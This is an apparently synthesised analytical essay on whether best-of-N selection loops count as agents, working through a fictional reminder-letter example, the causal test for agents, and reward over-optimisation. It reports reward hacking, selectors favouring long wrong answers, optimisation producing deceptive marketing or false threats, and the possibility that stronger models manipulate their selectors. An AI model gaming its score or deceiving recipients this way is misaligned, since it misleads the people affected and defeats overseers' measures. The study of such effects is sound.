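# Threshold and continuum accounts of agency in systems that generate options and select among them

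## Generators, selectors and three answers about agency

A selection loop consists of a generator, which proposes candidate outputs, and a selector, which scores them and keeps the best one. The generator may be a language model sampled several times, a random number source, or a team of copywriters; the selector may be a formula or a trial on real people. Neither part needs a plan, but as the number of candidates grows, the pair's output looks more and more like the work of something trying to get a high score. Philosophers and AI researchers have not agreed on what makes something an agent, and their accounts point to three answers about such a pair: it becomes an agent at some definite point, it becomes one by degrees, or it never becomes one.

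*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) notes that some prominent researchers have called for AI systems that are explicitly non-agentic. People who use such tools often generate many outputs and keep the best. If adding this selection step can turn a tool into an agent, then a promise that the tool is non-agentic does not cover the system people actually run.

### The letter example

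Hardly any published work addresses this exact case, so the comparison relies on a shared, fictional example. Neither the example nor its arithmetic appears in the works discussed below.

A company wants customers to answer its reminder letters. A program drafts them, and each draft is equally likely to be plain ("Your form is due on Friday") or alarming ("Act now to avoid serious consequences"). The company mails each of N drafts to a small group of customers, counts the replies, and sends everyone the draft that drew the most. Unless otherwise noted, we assume that the trials are free of noise, so the counts show exactly how well each draft does, and that alarming letters draw more replies than plain ones.

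The generator is equally likely to produce a plain draft or an alarming one, whatever the value of N. With N = 1 there is no selection, so half of mailings are alarming. With N = 2 a plain letter goes out only when both drafts are plain, which happens one time in four, so the share of alarming mailings rises to 75%. With N = 10 a plain letter goes out once in 1,024 campaigns, and with N = 1,000 the chance is below one in 10^300.

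Versions of this exist. In *Using behavioural insights to improve our customer communications* (2019), Companies House, the British register of companies, described a trial of four human-written reminder letters on 481,888 companies. It estimated that replacing the old letter with the best-performing one for every eligible company would get 5,927 more of them to file on time. Machines now draft text too. Researchers on advertising text typically sample varied texts from a model and test them online, according to *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025). For notifications written by language models, *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* (2026) lists reported gains in click-through rate of 1% to 14.5%, but notes that other changes to the systems may explain part of them.

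The example assumes that the alarming letter wins. This isn't always so, since the winning Companies House letter appealed to a social norm, but the assumption is plausible. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimised language models for success with simulated audiences, and a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, even though the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful. El and Zou changed the models themselves, whereas the letter company only picks among drafts, but in both cases what gets a response may not be honest.

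### Where the score comes from

The reply count is an outcome-based score: the company reads it off from what each letter brings about when real people receive it. It could save postage by using a fixed scoring model, a program that looks at a draft and predicts how well it would do. Such a prediction can be quite loose. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a scoring model trained on the real performance of advertisements. Shown two texts it had not met before, it picked the better performer about 57% of the time, against 50% for guessing. (Some of that shortfall may come from noise in the performance data.)

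The more important difference between the two companies, beyond accuracy, is that only one adapts when customers change. Suppose customers tire of alarming letters and begin to answer only plain ones. Both companies' loops select equally hard, but the company that runs trials will send plain letters in its next campaign, even if nobody notices why. The company with the fixed model will keep sending alarming letters, and getting no replies, until somebody retrains it.

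An outcome-based score also undermines a familiar distinction between tools and agents. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* describes a tool as calculating which action would maximise some quantity and reporting the answer, while an agent calculates the answer and carries out the action. By that standard, a letter program that only recommended the winner to a clerk would be a tool, even though it had already had N letters mailed to real customers to find that winner.

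### Which part would be the agent

There are at least three candidates for agency: the generator, the selector and the whole loop. The generator is a poor candidate because raising N does not change it. The selector compares numbers but does not write letters. Only the loop's output shifts towards replies as N grows, so the loop is the natural candidate to ask about.

A system can make discoveries even when its generator proposes candidates at random. *CADS* (2026) measured what a language model adds when it proposes the candidates in a partly simulated biological screening loop. With random proposals, the loop certified an average of 2.60 true discoveries. With twice as many readings it certified 11.30, and with four times as many, 20.20. Using the language model Qwen as the proposer, with an informative prompt and no extra readings, added 2.90. The generator does matter, since a well-informed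 proposer that was not a language model added 10.05. This loop also runs in rounds, which makes it richer than the letter company's. Still, it would often have been wrong to credit its discoveries to a clever generator.

In a post in the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues argue that agency is relative to a frame, the set of variables in one's model. In their example, Mr Jones waters his lawn with a sprinkler. If the sprinkler breaks, he has no agency in a model that contains only the sprinkler and the grass, though he can still walk around his garden. By the same reasoning, a model that contains only the drafting program cannot represent a goal about replies, but one that includes the trials and the mailing may be able to. A wider model also includes the company's managers, who chose to count replies, and they will matter to anyone who thinks the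 loop has no goal of its own.

### What agency means here

Agency here means goal-directedness, which the same post describes as acting as if trying to direct the world in some particular direction. Agency in this sense is separate from consciousness and responsibility. Symons and Abumusab (2024), in *Social Agency for Artifacts*, cite Kenneth Himma's contrary view that agency presupposes consciousness. They distinguish agency from moral agency, using the example of a Tesla that crashes on autopilot. To judge how much to blame the driver, we need to know which decisions the software made, and we can know this without thinking that the car itself can be blamed. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) also defines AI agency without requiring humanlike mental states.

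Most measures of goal-directedness build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's account of when we can say that a thing has a goal. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes three ways of predicting what an object will do. One can use physics. One can assume that the object will work as designed, as people do with alarm clocks. Or one can adopt the intentional stance, which means treating the object as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want given its place in the world, and predicting that it will act to get what it wants. Dennett holds that if this last strategy reliably predicts a large amount of an object's behaviour, the object really does have beliefs and desires, and there is no further fact about whether it has them.

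Dennett answers the worry that this counts everything as an agent by excluding cases where ascribing a desire doesn't improve prediction. A lectern behaves exactly like something that wants to stay where it is, but everyone already knew it would stay put and chose the desire to fit. The same test can be applied to the letter loop. Suppose an outsider is told which letters draw replies and that the system wants replies, and is then asked for a forecast. The outsider says "alarming". At N = 1 this is right half the time, which is no better than chance. At N = 2 it is right three times in four, and at N = 10 about 999 times in 1,000.

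An engineer might object that we don't need to talk about wanting, because the selector simply keeps whichever letter gets the most replies. Dennett answers this sort of objection with a story about Martians who can predict a stockbroker's every finger movement from physics. They would still miss something real, which is that countless other movements would have placed the same order. The letter loop has a modest pattern of this kind. If the drafting program were replaced, or the letters were written in another language, the loop would still send whatever draws the most replies.

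The loop does not have a rich goal. On Dennett's terms, it probably has about as much of a goal as a thermostat does. Dennett observes that a thermostat's control mechanism could as easily regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so its "beliefs" are hardly about heat. Similarly, the selector would maximise complaints just as well if it were given the count of complaints.

### The three answers

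The threshold account holds that a definite condition separates agents from everything else. In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) defend this account without requiring agents to be alive or conscious. They define an agent as a system whose actions and goals always depend on its accessible history, its adaptive repertoire and its external environment, and change these in turn. They argue that there is a "categorical difference" between having agency and having some agent-like qualities because people treat the two differently. We rely on machines but do not trust them, they argue, and we keep fail-safes around anything that is merely agent-like. This argument is weaker than it looks, because people can draw a sharp line in how they treat things that differ only by degree. The law, for example, sets a fixed voting age even though people mature gradually.

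Other papers set different thresholds. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) requires five elements and holds that a system lacking any of them may optimise but is not an agent, though it allows degrees of agency among systems that have all five. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) requires that a system transform the information it receives irreversibly and in a way that can adapt over time.

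The account's strength is that none of its conditions is a number of candidates. It would be hard to justify saying that the letter loop becomes an agent at N = 38 rather than 37, but a condition on structure gives a reason for where the line falls. The letter company begins each campaign with the same coin and no memory of the last, so on a natural reading of van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, the loop fails at N = 1,000 for the same reason it fails at N = 2. Under a different condition, such as whether the system's behaviour would change if its effects did, the loop might count as an agent as soon as there are two letters to choose between.

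On the continuum account, there is no such line. Symons and Abumusab ask whether dolphins, bonobos and human infants pass the usual thresholds, and add that the same self-driving car may have much agency on a motorway and little in a crowded city. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) calls this kind of spectrum "agenticness". Dennett finds "no magic moment" at which real representation of the world begins in the progression from thermostats through household robots to people. In its most ambitious form, the account holds that calling the loop an agent explains nothing further once one has said how strongly it selects, how many kinds of letter it can choose among and how fast it follows a change in the customers.

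The drawback is that there are several scales, and they can rank systems differently. In their post, MacDermott and colleagues rank a human above a fish and a fish above a thermostat, but the Go program AlphaGo exceeds humans in coherence and has far fewer options open to it. Raising N in the letter example moves the loop up only one scale, because even at N = 1,000 it can still send only two kinds of letter.

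The third answer is "never". Abram Demski's essay *Selection vs Control* describes a filter, which rejects some things and accepts others, as the most basic form of selection, and compares it to selection bias in statistics. The comparison supports the sceptic. A telephone survey that reaches only people who are at home in the afternoon over-represents pensioners, but nobody supposes that the survey was pursuing them. In the same way, an alarming letter exists because a coin fell that way, and it went out because the others did worse. Nothing wrote a letter in order to get replies. If there is a goal here, it is the company's. This position differs from setting a very high threshold, because the sceptic thinks that rejecting is the wrong kind of process and that no amount of it would produce agency.

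Demski does not go so far. He counts the filter as a weak optimiser, limited because it gets only one iteration, and he regards chess programs, which examine and discard huge numbers of moves, as clearly agent-like. The sceptic therefore has to explain what a chess program does besides discarding moves. The filter is a standard hard case, and the wiki page *Comparison of terms related to agency* lists the "single-step filter" with the thermostat, the bottle cap and evolution as cases for testing a definition.

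### Smooth quantities, vague words and sudden dangers

When these camps argue, they often treat three separate questions as one: whether the underlying quantity changes smoothly, whether the word "agent" has a sharp boundary, and whether the danger has a sharp boundary.

The ancient puzzle of the heap helps to separate them. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn a non-heap into a heap, so it seems that a million grains are not a heap either. Most theorists think this argument contains a mistake, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), partly because people use words like "heap" successfully all the time. They disagree about where the mistake is. Epistemicists hold that "heap" has an exact boundary but that we cannot find out where it is. Their view is hard to believe but consistent, so a smoothly varying quantity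 does not by itself prove that the word has no exact boundary.

If the sand is piled on a flat roof, its weight increases grain by grain. No particular grain makes it a heap, yet a builder who is told not to leave a heap of sand there knows what to do. At some load the roof suddenly gives way, and that load doesn't depend on the meaning of "heap".

The letter example is like the sand example in most respects. Going from ten drafts to eleven cuts the chance of a plain letter from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 2,048, a change as minor as adding a grain. But going from one draft to two cuts it from a half to a quarter, which is large enough to give anyone who wants a threshold a natural place to put it. A defender of degrees can restore the small steps by having the company test two drafts in some of its campaigns and one in the rest. As the share of campaigns with two drafts rises from none to all, the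 share of alarming mailings climbs evenly from 50% to 75%.

Danger can rise sharply with N while the original measure, the share of alarming letters, barely changes. If one draft in 1,000 contains a false threat of prosecution and draws more replies than any other, such a draft is selected in about 1% of campaigns when N = 10 and 63% when N = 1,000. The share of alarming letters hardly moves over that range because it is already 99.9% at N = 10. Recipients' reactions can also make the harm jump suddenly. If the sender is a bank, a few alarmed customers are a nuisance, but enough of them on one morning cause a bank run.

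## How outputs change as more candidates are tried

The coin-toss arithmetic in the letter example is a special case of a rule that gives the exact probability of every output for any generator, any selector and any number of candidates, N. Any attempt to place a selection loop on a scale of agency, or to find a threshold on that scale, has to start from this rule.

### The best of N draws

Line up everything the generator might produce, from the lowest score to the highest, and suppose for simplicity that no two outputs tie. Pick one output, y. Let A be the chance that a single draw scores no higher than y, and let B be the chance that it scores lower than y. The draws are independent, so the chance that none of the N candidates beats y is A^N. That includes batches in which every candidate scored lower than y, which means that y never turned up, and such batches have probability B^N. Subtracting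 them leaves the batches that y wins:

chance that the loop sends y = A^N − B^N

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues prove this formula in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2025) and derive most of their other results from it. For an alarming letter, A is 1 and B is 1/2, so the chance is 1 − 1/2^N.

When a generator has three possible outputs, the middle-scoring one's share can rise and then fall as N grows, even though the generator and the selector stay the same. Beirami and colleagues use a generator that produces its worst-scoring output 30% of the time, its middle one 60% and its best one 10%. By the formula, the middle output's share rises from 60% to 72% at N = 2, then falls to 35% at N = 10 and 0.5% at N = 50, because more and more batches contain the best output.

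### How far selection shifts the output

A language model writing a long text has too many possible outputs to list the probability of each, so it is easier to describe an output by its percentile u, the share of the generator's outputs that score lower. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of N draws lands below u only if all N do, which has probability u^N. The loop therefore returns an output at percentile u about N × u^(N−1) times as often as the generator alone would. At N = 10, an output at the very top becomes ten times as likely and a median one about a fiftieth as likely.

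KL divergence takes the logarithm of this ratio and averages it over the outputs that the loop sends. The logarithm is log N + (N−1) log u. For the best of N draws, log u averages −1/N, so the result is

KL divergence = log N − (N−1)/N

A simpler measure is the win rate, the chance that the loop's output outscores one fresh draw from the generator, with a tie counting as half a win. If the loop selects from N candidates, the fresh draw brings the total to N + 1. Without ties, each candidate is equally likely to score highest, so the win rate is N/(N + 1). Ties can only lower this figure.

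| N | KL divergence, at most (nats) | Win rate, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 66.7% |
| 10 | 1.40 | 90.9% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% |

Once N is large, each tenfold increase in N adds about 2.3 nats, so equal steps along this scale require exponentially more candidates. The win rate is already close to its maximum at N = 100.

The table's divergences are given as "at most" because Beirami and colleagues proved that log N − (N−1)/N is only an upper bound. Research papers had commonly given it as the exact divergence. The derivation above assumes that each output takes up a negligible share of the percentile scale, which is nearly true of long texts but false of a generator that often repeats itself. If no output has a probability above δ, the formula's error is at most 2N(N−1)δ. With δ at one in a million, that limit is about 0.02 nats at N = 100 and 2 nats at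 N = 1,000. When Beirami and colleagues gave the language model Gemma 9B questions with few sensible answers, such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already well above their tighter estimates at N of about 20.

### When the generator has nothing better to offer

The letter example is an extreme case of a generator that repeats itself, since it has only two kinds of output. Beirami and colleagues work through the same case with the outputs labelled 0 and 1, and their expressions give these values:

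| N | Chance of an alarming letter | KL divergence (nats) | Bound from the formula (nats) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 0.13 | 0.19 | 62.5% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 0.32 | 0.43 | 68.8% |
| 4 | 93.8% | 0.46 | 0.64 | 71.9% |
| 8 | 99.6% | 0.67 | 1.20 | 74.8% |

The divergence levels off at log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the bound grows without limit. The win rate levels off at 75%, because half of the fresh drafts are also alarming, and the selected draft can only tie with them.

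A selector can only choose among the drafts in its batch. By N = 8, almost every batch contains an alarming draft, so a ninth draft rarely changes which kind of letter goes out. Extra candidates also eventually stop making much difference for any generator with a finite list of outputs. If the top-scoring output has probability ε, the divergence cannot exceed log(1/ε). For a generator that picks evenly among L outputs, the divergence levels off when N is around L.

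N measures the company's effort, and KL divergence measures how much that effort changes its mailings. A continuum account that ranked loops by N would put a company that tests 1,000 drafts far above one that tests ten, although their mailings are almost identical. Ranking by divergence avoids this problem, but it makes a loop's position depend as much on the generator as on the selector. If the drafting program began to produce, once in 10,000 drafts, a letter that drew even more replies, the ceiling on divergence would rise from 0.69 to 9.21 nats even though the selector had not changed.

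Divergence is not a good scale of agency either, because it registers any shift in the outputs, whatever its direction. If the company stamped a random serial number on every letter, the divergence would be infinite because the generator never writes such texts, but the number of customers replying would not increase. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, similarly warn against using KL divergence to compare different methods of optimisation, because a change unrelated to the score can add a lot of divergence, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal. They found that reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model itself, needed far more divergence than best-of-N for a similar improvement. Divergence is best used to compare the same loop at different values of N.

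### Smooth laws that look like thresholds

The system selects a rare output that outscores everything else, like the false threat of prosecution, whenever it is among the candidates. If each draw has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing that output, the probability of selecting it from N candidates is 1 − 0.9999^N.

| N | Chance that the rare output turns up |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
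| 100,000 | over 99.99% |

Each extra candidate raises the chance of getting the rare output by at most one in 10,000, and raising that chance from 10% to 90% takes an increase in N from about 1,050 to about 23,000. The change looks sudden because people usually vary N by factors of ten and plot it on a logarithmic axis, which squeezes those 22,000 candidates into a short stretch. A few runs of the loop at N = 100 will probably show nothing odd, while runs at N = 100,000 will produce the rare output almost every time, so someone comparing them could easily conclude that the system had acquired a new ability or a new aim somewhere in between.

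Selection pressure can also rise in steps, for the same reason. Beirami and colleagues plot the divergence for a generator with five outputs, in which the best has a chance of 1 in 10,000 and the others are equally likely. The curve levels off early, then climbs again around N = 10,000, so an observer who saw only the plateau might wrongly conclude that more selection would have no effect. In another of their examples, the top three outputs have chances of 1 in 10, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, and the curve rises again around N = 1,000 and N = 100,000.

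This weakens one argument for a threshold, that a loop which suddenly does something new has become a different kind of thing. In these examples, the rule A^N − B^N holds throughout, and the generator could produce the "sudden" behaviour from the start. Threshold accounts based on a system's structure are unaffected, because they never relied on a jump in behaviour. The staircase also makes it hard to place a loop on a continuum using a test at modest N, because the curve may change again after a flat stretch.

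### When the score is not what people want

People usually use a score as a stand-in for something else they want, although the discussion so far has treated a high score as the goal. The letter company that uses a fixed scoring model wants replies but selects for predicted replies. Even the company that runs trials presumably wants forms returned on time, but its trials count any reply, including an angry one. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Researchers call it over-optimisation when more selection on the stand-in makes the outcome people want worse.

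The generator with three outputs shows how this can happen. Suppose people want the middle output, but the selector wrongly gives the rare one a higher score. As more candidates are tried, the chance of getting the output people want first rises from 60% to 72%, then falls towards zero, while the average score keeps rising.

The standard experiment dates from 2022. Gao and colleagues wanted to know how true quality changes with N, but paying people to judge so many texts would have cost too much. They let a large reward model, a program trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer, play the part of the people. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its verdicts, used the small ones as selectors, and checked the winners against the gold model. Gold scores rose at first and later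 fell. With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score fitted

gain = d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants that depend on the selector. Gao and colleagues chose this form after seeing results up to N = 1,000, and it went on to predict those up to N = 60,000. (They calculated the divergence with log N − (N−1)/N, so the law is strictly about N.)

The formula describes a very gradual decline. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that d, where the divergence is four times as large. If quality peaked at N = 100, half of the peak gain would remain at N of about 100,000, and the loop would do no better than a single draw only at about 5 million. β decreased smoothly as reward models got larger. The only threshold Gao and colleagues reported was in the amount of training data. Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained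 on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

Random error in the score cannot by itself explain a decline. Gao and colleagues show that if the score equals true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve, stronger selection still improves true quality, but by less than it raises the score. If the letter company mails each draft to a small group, part of the winner's lead will be due to luck, but testing more drafts will not make the mailings worse on average. Quality falls only if the selector misjudges the unusual outputs that strong selection brings up. For example, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keep giving longer answers higher scores well past the point where length helps.

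### Which answers reach the top

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) explains the decline for questions whose answers are either right or wrong. The loop succeeds when the best-scoring right answer scores higher than the best-scoring wrong one. With two candidates, success depends mostly on which group tends to score higher, but with thousands it depends on which group has more extreme scores. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, the highest of n scores is roughly √(2 log n) standard deviations above the average, so the group with the wider spread eventually produces the top score even if its average is lower.

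When right answers have the higher average and wrong answers the wider spread, accuracy rises and then falls. Yano and colleagues estimate that the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at

N = exp((difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²))

This number is very sensitive to the spreads. If right answers score one point higher on average, the crossover comes at about 7 candidates when the standard deviations differ by half a point, and at about 3,000 when they differ by a quarter of a point. So two selectors that look equally good on ordinary answers may reach the crossover at very different numbers of candidates.

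The condition seems to be common. Yano and colleagues used several highly ranked reward models to score 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairings of a mathematics or programming problem with a language model. In the settings they summarise, right answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers were often more spread out. Their theory also allows three other patterns: steady improvement, steady decline, and a decline followed by a recovery.

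Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, find the same four patterns. They also state a theorem that, for any bounded measure of true quality, average quality under best-of-N either keeps moving in one direction or changes direction exactly once. The theorem is too strong as stated. Suppose the only good outputs are those scoring between the top 10% and the top 1%, and those in the top 1 in 100,000. By the formula for the best of N draws, the chance of a good output is then 9% at N = 1, 70% at N = 20, 1% at N = 1,000 and almost 100% at N = 1 million, so average quality changes direction twice. The theorem holds if true quality changes direction at most once as the score increases. That may well be the usual case, but a loop whose output quality has peaked and fallen could in principle recover.

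Khalaf and colleagues call the value of N with the best true quality the "hacking threshold". Despite the name, true quality changes smoothly around this value, so slightly overshooting it barely lowers quality. The threshold is not evidence that anything about the loop changes there.

Their experiments do show that a small flaw in the score is enough. In one, they generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the score agree perfectly with true quality except in the top 5%, where higher scores meant lower quality. Once N reached about 50, a softer selector, which favours high scorers without always taking the highest, achieved about 10% higher true quality than best-of-N. At N = 50, the highest scorer comes from the top 5% about 92% of the time, so best-of-N was almost always choosing from the range where the score was wrong.

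### Recent experiments with flawed scores

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) measured how much accuracy a flawed selector can lose. They sampled answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, and used a reward model to pick one from each batch of up to 512. The problems came from GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH-500 (harder mathematics) and BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning tasks).

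| Test | Best accuracy at any N | Accuracy at N = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% |

Accuracy on BigBench-Hard fell by nine tenths within a range of N that a company could easily afford. The reward model was scoring tasks unlike those it was trained on, and Yu and colleagues say it favoured long, elaborate answers whether or not they were correct. In one of their examples, a wordy wrong answer to an arithmetic problem about laundry scored higher than almost every other response.

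In *Best-of-Majority*, Di, Ji and colleagues (2026) paired Qwen3-4B, a small language model, with a reward model built for mathematics. On problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, the accuracy of best-of-N, which picks the highest-scoring of N answers, tended to fall as they raised N from 100 to 2,000. On MATH-500, with 500 candidates per problem, best-of-N reached 83.6% accuracy, while picking the most common answer reached 86.4%.

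Both groups found fixes that penalize or exclude unusual outputs. Yu and colleagues lowered the score of answers unlike those the language model typically gives, which raised accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512 from 71.5% to 81.1%. On BigBench-Hard, their best result, 22.1%, came from dropping the reward model and selecting only for familiarity. Di and colleagues discarded answers that made up too small a share of the batch and then took the highest-scoring of the rest, which reached 87.4% on MATH-500 at the best setting. Both fixes also make rare but excellent answers less likely to be selected, and finding such answers is the usual reason for raising N.

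Better selectors postpone the decline, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the 2022 design with newer models. They trained selectors with between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a gold model with 70 billion parameters. They tried values of N up to 8,192 on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest true quality each selector reached. This peak grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest selector, this curve fit with an R² of 0.992, although the plain logarithm did nearly as well (0.990).

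Their proposed explanation is that the gain from selection cannot exceed σ√(2K), where K is the KL divergence and σ is the standard deviation of true quality. A similar limit applies with the logarithm of the amount of data in place of K, so selecting harder than the data supports brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. Since K is roughly log N for N candidates, this suggests that the number of candidates worth trying grows in proportion to the number of comparisons used to build the selector.

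### Gradual or abrupt

Average true quality usually turns down gradually as the number of candidates, N, grows. The law of Gao and colleagues has no abrupt change in slope, and in the bell-curve model of Yano and colleagues, the best wrong answer's lead grows only as fast as the square root of log N. Even the worst-case mathematics is smooth. According to *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), best-of-N in some cases falls short of the ideal by an amount that grows with the square root of N, so four times as many candidates can double the shortfall. The proof uses a different bad case for each N. Each case relies on an output that the generator produces with a chance of at least 3/N, which, by the same rare-output calculation as before, turns up in more than 95% of batches of N.

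But an average can hide abrupt changes in individual cases. On any one question the loop sends either a right answer or a wrong one, and if a wrong answer has the top score, the loop selects it in every batch where it appears. The curves slope gently because different questions and batches go wrong at different values of N. A company that sends one letter to all its customers gets a single draw from the distribution, not the average, so if a disastrous draft scores highest, every customer receives it.

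The trends may also not continue. Gao and colleagues pointed out that their models were too weak to manipulate the selector deliberately, and that stronger ones might, perhaps with abrupt changes that break the fitted law. However, these experiments give no evidence that raising N without changing the generator would lead to such manipulation.

Over-optimisation also affects which goal, if any, an observer should ascribe to a loop. With few candidates, assuming that the loop seeks correct answers leads to much the same predictions as assuming that it seeks high scores, but with many candidates the predictions differ. On BigBench-Hard at N = 512, an observer who expected correct answers would have been right 1.7% of the time. Expecting the highest-scoring candidate would have been right every time, but only because the selector works that way, so the success is as trivial as predicting that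 Dennett's lectern will stay put. A fairer test, closer to what measures such as MEG attempt, would have the observer predict outputs from only a description of what the reward model scores highly, such as long answers with many steps.

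## The causal test for agents and where it draws the line

A system may accidentally behave just as an observer would expect something with a goal to behave. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) describes a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water, but it would not grow if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is different, because it would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

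Their causal test rests on this difference. A system is an agent if its policy, the rule by which it picks its actions, would change if its actions affected the world differently. Kenton and colleagues propose this as an improvement on a definition by Laurent Orseau and colleagues, which counts a system as an agent if assuming it has a goal shortens the description of its behaviour. That definition depends only on what the system actually does, so it may count the rock as an agent. It also works poorly for very simple systems, since the description of a single two-way choice can hardly be shortened. The letter company makes such a choice, between plain and alarming.

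### The mouse on the ice

The main example in *Discovering Agents* is a mouse that stands in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. Choosing right gets the mouse the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) and choosing left 30% of the time, so a mouse that wants cheese chooses right.

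The mouse's choice, the square it ends up in, and whether it gets the cheese vary each time it plays. These are the object-level variables. Each has a mechanism, which is the rule for how it depends on its direct causes. For the choice, the mechanism is the mouse's policy; for the mouse's position, it is the slipperiness of the ice; and for getting the cheese, it is where the cheese tends to be.

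An experimenter can intervene on an object-level variable or on a mechanism. Pushing the mouse to the left in one round changes an object-level variable and leaves every mechanism unchanged. A mechanism intervention changes a rule for many rounds, so that the mouse has a chance to learn about it. Suppose the experimenter starts putting the cheese on the left 90% of the time. Going left now wins 70% of the time, and a mouse that has learned this will change its policy. If the experimenter had moved the cheese in only one round, the mouse could not have known and would have gone right as usual.

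The procedure begins by finding out which mechanisms respond to which. The experimenter holds everything else fixed, varies one mechanism, and checks whether another changes. The mouse's policy responds to the location of the cheese, but it also responds to the ice: if the floor became so slippery that the mouse usually went the wrong way, it would do better to choose left in order to end up on the right. Yet the mouse presumably has no interest in ice for its own sake. To separate what an agent wants from what merely stands in the way, Kenton and colleagues pick out certain links between mechanisms, which they call terminal edges. A link from the mechanism of an outcome to the mechanism of an action is terminal if it meets two conditions:

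1. The action's mechanism still responds to the outcome's mechanism after the experimenter has cut the outcome off from everything it affects.
2. The action's mechanism no longer responds once the experimenter has cut the action off from everything *it* affects.

The cheese meets both conditions. It meets the first because nothing in the model depends on getting the cheese, so there are no effects to cut. It meets the second because the mouse would have no reason to keep track of the cheese if the mouse's choice had no effect on where it ended up. The ice fails the first condition, because the mouse would stop adjusting to the ice if its position made no difference to its chance of getting cheese.

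A mechanical rule then identifies the agents. At each terminal edge, the variable whose mechanism responds is a decision, and the variable whose mechanism it responds to is a utility, which is what the decision is for. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal edges belong to the same agent. If there are no terminal edges, as in a simple chain where each event triggers the next, there are no agents.

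### Thermostats and trained policies

Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. An existing thermostat will still switch it on whenever the room is cold, making the room colder. The thermostat does not adapt, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that it is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the rewired heater, they would have built a different thermostat. The thermostat together with the process that created it therefore does adapt, and counts as an agent.

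Kenton and colleagues reach the same two conclusions about reinforcement learning. Training adjusts a program until it earns a high reward in some environment, and developers then usually freeze the resulting policy. Training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, so the training process and the policy together are an agent. The frozen policy alone is generally not an agent, because it no longer responds to changes in what its actions do. Kenton and colleagues admit that having to consider the creation process may seem inconvenient, but they regard it as an insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

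The word "generally" matters because a frozen policy can sometimes receive information about the change as an input. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in *Agency from a causal perspective*, point out that people can teach language models some things in the prompt. A model told that customers have started to prefer plain letters may well write plain letters without retraining. One can describe this as a new policy or as the old policy with a new input, and it is not obvious which description is right.

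A letter company that ran its trials once and used the winning letter for the next ten years would be like the thermostat. A process that responded to customers produced the letter, but the letter no longer changes in response to them.

### One draft or two

Kenton and colleagues do not discuss best-of-N selection, so the application to letters and its arithmetic are not theirs. The simplest model of the company has two object-level variables, the kind of letter it sends to everyone and the number of replies. The letter's mechanism is the probability that it is alarming, and the replies' mechanism is the customers' taste, which has so far favoured alarming letters. Suppose that taste reverses, so that plain letters draw the replies, and stays reversed through both the trials and the mailings.

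With N = 1, half the mailings are alarming both before and after the change. The company's system does not respond to the change, so it is not an agent. With N = 2, the share of alarming mailings falls from 75% to 25%.

That response also meets the conditions for a terminal edge. Nothing in the model depends on the number of replies, so the first condition holds without any cutting. The second holds because, if customers replied at the same rate regardless of a letter's tone, the drafts would tie, the company would pick between them at random, and half the mailings would be alarming whatever that rate was. So the choice of letter is a decision, the number of replies is its utility, and the loop is an agent at N = 2.

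With N drafts, the reversal lowers the share of alarming mailings by 1 − 1/2^(N−1), which is 50 percentage points at N = 2, 75 at N = 3 and 99.8 at N = 10. The drop keeps growing with N, but the test's verdict changes only once, at N = 2, the smallest number of drafts that allows any selection.

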